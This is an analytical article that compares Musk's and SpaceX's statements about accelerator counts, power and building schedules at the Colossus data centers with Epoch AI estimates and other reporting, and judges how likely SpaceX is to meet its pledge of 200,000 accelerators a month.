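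Musk's counts become more reliable once the accelerators are installed. On September 17, *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) used Epoch AI's data to put the two Memphis complexes at 670,000 accelerators. A week later, Musk's figures implied about 780,000. The difference of about 110,000 matches the size of one SpaceX block, and SpaceX's figure of 1.7 GW for the end of September supports the higher count.

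### Earlier promises and what happened

Most of Musk's earlier promises about the Memphis sites have come true in volume, but several came true months late.

| Statement | What happened | Timing | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024: Colossus 1 will double from 100,000 accelerators in a few months | Epoch AI dates 200,000 H100-equivalents to February 2025 | Five and a half months | Reached |
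| July 2025: the first of 550,000 GB200s and GB300s will start at Colossus 2 within weeks | First 110,000 running by October 19, 2025 | One to two months late | Reached by September 2026, by Musk's count |
| January 2026: Colossus 2 is at 1 GW | About 239 MW of IT power at the time | Five to ten months late | Reached since |
| Early 2026: SpaceX's listing documents plan another 220,000 GB300s | Cooling and power in place by mid-June | On time, in Epoch AI's judgment | Reached |
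| August 2026: over 2 GW in total at the end of the year | 1.7 GW at the end of September | Not yet due | 0.3 GW short in September |
| September 2026: 220,000 more GB300s will start the following week | SpaceX's September total suggests they were installed | Start date unconfirmed | Probably installed |

Colossus 1 remains SpaceX's best result. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100-equivalents there to September 2, 2024, which fits xAI's account of a 122-day build. The second 100,000 took 168 days, longer than the first, even though the building was already in use. Some of that time may reflect a delay in Epoch AI's records, since each date is only the earliest at which it had evidence.

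The plan for 550,000 accelerators at Colossus 2 is the closest precedent for the pledge, because it involved the same site and some of the same hardware. Musk gave a start date, which slipped by a month or two, but no finish date. Installing all 550,000 took 14 months from his July 2025 post, an average of about 39,000 a month. SpaceX now wants to install 200,000 a month, or 600,000 every three months.

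Musk's January claim of 1 GW was the least accurate. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling. That was still more than the accelerators needed, since Epoch AI's log shows only the first cluster running. If Musk was including cooling, Colossus 2 passed 1 GW by mid-June, five months after he claimed it. If he meant IT power alone, it passed 1 GW some time between August and late November.

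Epoch AI, an independent group with no shares to sell, was also too optimistic about this milestone, though unlike Musk it did not claim that the gigawatt already existed. It had forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW in February 2026, and by January it expected May. Both forecasts were for facility power, so they missed by roughly four months and one month.

Generating equipment has sometimes arrived early. According to SemiAnalysis, the turbine owner Solaris expected in September 2025 to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, including about 240 MW at Colossus 1. By July 2026, the Southaven plant alone had more than 1.2 GW of turbines. Some of those may have come from other suppliers, but SpaceX still obtained turbines faster than Solaris's schedule required.

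The August forecast of more than 2 GW is the easiest to meet. SpaceX needs 0.3 GW more than it had in September, or about 160,000 GB300s, which is fewer than it plans to put in any one of its newest buildings. Meeting that forecast would be weak evidence that SpaceX can fulfill the October pledge, which requires several times as many GB300s.

### The newest buildings, one by one

Musk's schedule for the last months of 2026 comes down to one building a month, each holding about 200,000 GB300s.

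| Building | GB300s | Musk's date | Evidence by December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroharder, Memphis area | 220,000 | Before the October call | Cooling and power for a cluster of this size by mid-June |
| Minihard, Memphis | 220,000 | About October 1 | Building finished; accelerators probably installed |
| Gun Range, Southaven | 220,000 | End of November | No public confirmation that it is running |
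| Spam, Southaven | About 200,000 | December | Not yet due |

Macroharder was converted from an existing building. Musk announced on December 30, 2025, that xAI had bought a third building (Abdullahi, 2025, *Elon Musk Is Turning ‘Colossus’ Data Center Into a 2-Gigawatt AI Behemoth*). It is almost certainly the one Epoch AI calls Building 2, where contractors were starting work on the outdoor condensers in early April. By mid-June, Epoch AI believed SpaceX had installed the 220,000 GB300s mentioned in SpaceX's listing documents. If they went into this building, SpaceX took five and a half months from purchase to completion.

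Minihard's completion date is less clear. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it took about five months to build, but in August Epoch AI didn't expect Building 3, which must be the same one, to be complete until February 25, 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues seem to mean the building itself, while Epoch AI's date includes three more arrays of dry coolers that it expected SpaceX to add near the first two buildings. SpaceX could run Minihard before that date with mobile coolers, which Epoch AI thought it might need even in February.

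SpaceX's total for the end of September probably already included Minihard's accelerators. If so, they count toward the third quarter, and any accelerators SpaceX adds from October to December must be installed in Gun Range, Spam or another building.

Gun Range is the first real test of the pledge since the call, and there is no public evidence that it started on time. The end-of-November date was always ambitious, since it fell 90 days after Southaven approved the design on September 1. SpaceX says it got the first cluster at Colossus 2 running in 91 days, but that was in an existing building. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected construction alone at Gun Range to take about four months, which would mean finishing in early January at the earliest. SpaceX may have started preparing the ground before the city's vote, but the data hall still had no walls in mid-September.

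A delay of just five or six weeks at Gun Range would push 220,000 accelerators, more than a month of the pledge, into 2027. That would not be a serious failure in itself, since the building would add the same capacity whether it opened in November or January.

Musk announced Spam in late October together with his date for Gun Range. Harress (2026) covered the announcement on November 5 in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, and ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reported that SpaceX planned to open both by the end of the year. Spam would therefore open about two months after it was announced. That is too little time to build a data center of that size from bare ground, so SpaceX must be converting an existing building or have begun construction well before the announcement.

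Work around Southaven appears to be continuing quickly. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in November that Musk was trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to settle noise complaints and partly to house construction workers. A company that expected to finish in a few weeks would have little need for so much housing, so the attempted purchases fit a long building program better than they fit the November and December dates.

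Electricity may be less of an obstacle than it was in the autumn. The Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on December 1 that the site was connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) grid and would add nearly a gigawatt of demand. Musk had described the connection in similar terms two days earlier, so the article may rest largely on his post. But it also mentions TVA's promise to keep power reliable and affordable, which suggests that the utility has acknowledged the connection.

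Gun Range and Spam together would need about 0.96 GW, including cooling. A full gigawatt from TVA would therefore be just enough to run both, provided Colossus 2's older buildings didn't need any of it. However, a site can draw much less power than its connection allows, such as 50 MW at first from a 1,000 MW line.

### Epoch AI's November estimate and Musk's reply to it

On November 27, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW of IT power and projected 1,776 MW for March 2027. In early December, Musk forecast that the current figure would roughly double in about 30 days, which would bring it to about 2,490 MW by early January.

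Epoch AI's forecast would require about 250,000 more accelerators over roughly four months, or some 60,000 a month. Musk's would require about 580,000 in one month, nearly three times the pace he pledged. By comparison, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened.

Epoch AI's estimate seems to be out of date, which makes Musk's forecast less surprising. It puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 584,000 accelerators at Epoch AI's conversion rate for the site. That is close to the 550,000 Musk counted in September, before Minihard started. If the estimate leaves out most of Minihard, Minihard, Gun Range and Spam together would add 640,000 accelerators and more than double the total.

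A comparison with SpaceX's own figures also suggests a delay. The Epoch AI column assumes that Colossus 1 stayed at 340 MW throughout.

| Date | SpaceX's nameplate compute | Epoch AI's IT power for both complexes |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2026 (Epoch AI: April 6) | 1.0 GW | 0.83 GW |
| End of June (Epoch AI: June 15) | 1.4 GW | 1.29 GW |
| End of September | 1.7 GW | 1.29 GW |
| November 27 | Not published | 1.59 GW |

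In late November, Epoch AI's estimate was still below the figure SpaceX had reported for the end of September. The two measures differ slightly, and some of SpaceX's accelerators may have been installed without power. Even so, the latest increase in Epoch AI's estimate probably reflects work SpaceX did before the pledge, and it can't show whether SpaceX has kept the pledge since.

Adding Colossus 1 to Musk's doubled figure gives about 2.8 GW, within the 2.5 to 3 GW he forecast in October for the end of the year. His December post therefore repeated the October forecast with only about four weeks left, and it implies that most of the increase outsiders can see must still happen in those weeks. If Epoch AI's count already included Minihard, then opening Gun Range and Spam would raise Colossus 2 to only about 2.1 GW, short of double, even if both opened on time.

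### The monthly pace so far

The table converts SpaceX's figures into accelerators per month at 1.9 kW per GB300, and Epoch AI's figures using Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| Evidence | Period in 2026 | Accelerators added per month |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Colossus 2 | April 6 to June 15 | 95,000 |
| SpaceX's nameplate compute | April to September | 61,000 |
| SpaceX's nameplate compute | July to September | 53,000 |
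| Epoch AI, Colossus 2 | August 12 to November 27 | 41,000 |
| Johnsen's forecast of October 20 | October | 160,000 to 260,000 |
| The pledge | From October or November | 200,000 |

The measured rates are between a fifth and a half of the pledge. Rounding makes the third-quarter rate uncertain, but it is at most about 70,000 a month. The spring rate may be too high, because SpaceX probably began installing that cluster before Epoch AI's April image.

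Epoch AI's estimate rose by the equivalent of about 144,000 accelerators between its November 6 page and its November 27 update, but the November 6 page still showed Epoch AI's June findings. Measured from June 15, the increase works out at about 27,000 a month, which is probably too low if the November estimate also lags behind installations. Dividing the increase by the three weeks between the page and the update gives just over 200,000 a month, which would make SpaceX appear exactly on schedule, but this calculation leaves out the months between June and November 6.

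Only Johnsen's forecast for October supports the pledged pace, and its range is wide because the transcripts give different figures. He made it late in the month, when much of the hardware must already have been on site, so it is more credible than a forecast for 2027. But he was forecasting nameplate compute rather than the number of accelerators online.

At 200,000 a month from October 20, SpaceX should have brought about 300,000 accelerators online by December 5. No one outside the company has confirmed any. This reflects the delay in evidence as much as SpaceX's progress, since neither its filings nor Epoch AI's estimates could yet show an accelerator switched on in November. Gun Range and Spam would together supply 420,000, enough to meet the pledged rate for the two months to New Year if both are running by then.

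### The next dates

| Date | What outsiders should be able to observe |
|---|---|
| December 9, 2026 | Cochise County's vote on the Arizona campus, unless the county postpones it |
| December 31, 2026 | Last day for Spam to open on Musk's schedule, and the date for his forecast of 2.5 to 3 GW |
| Early January 2027 | End of the 30 days in which Musk expects Colossus 2 to double, to about 2.5 GW |
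| Late January or February 2027 | SpaceX's nameplate compute for the end of December |
| March 2027 | Date of Epoch AI's 1,776 MW projection for Colossus 2 |

The Arizona vote may be postponed, because the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay it. Voltgrid News reported in late November that the county was drafting a reply. A postponement would not affect the accelerators due in 2026, but it would leave SpaceX less time for those due in 2027.

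Before SpaceX publishes its results, new satellite images could settle whether Gun Range has opened. They would show whether the roof and outdoor cooling are finished, and perhaps whether the fans are turning. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, so Gun Range should count toward its total for Colossus 2.

New capacity may appear late in Epoch AI's estimates. In its work on construction speeds, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless it has better evidence. If a roof were finished on November 30, 2026, Epoch AI would estimate a start date of April 29, 2027, even if SpaceX had switched on the accelerators in December.
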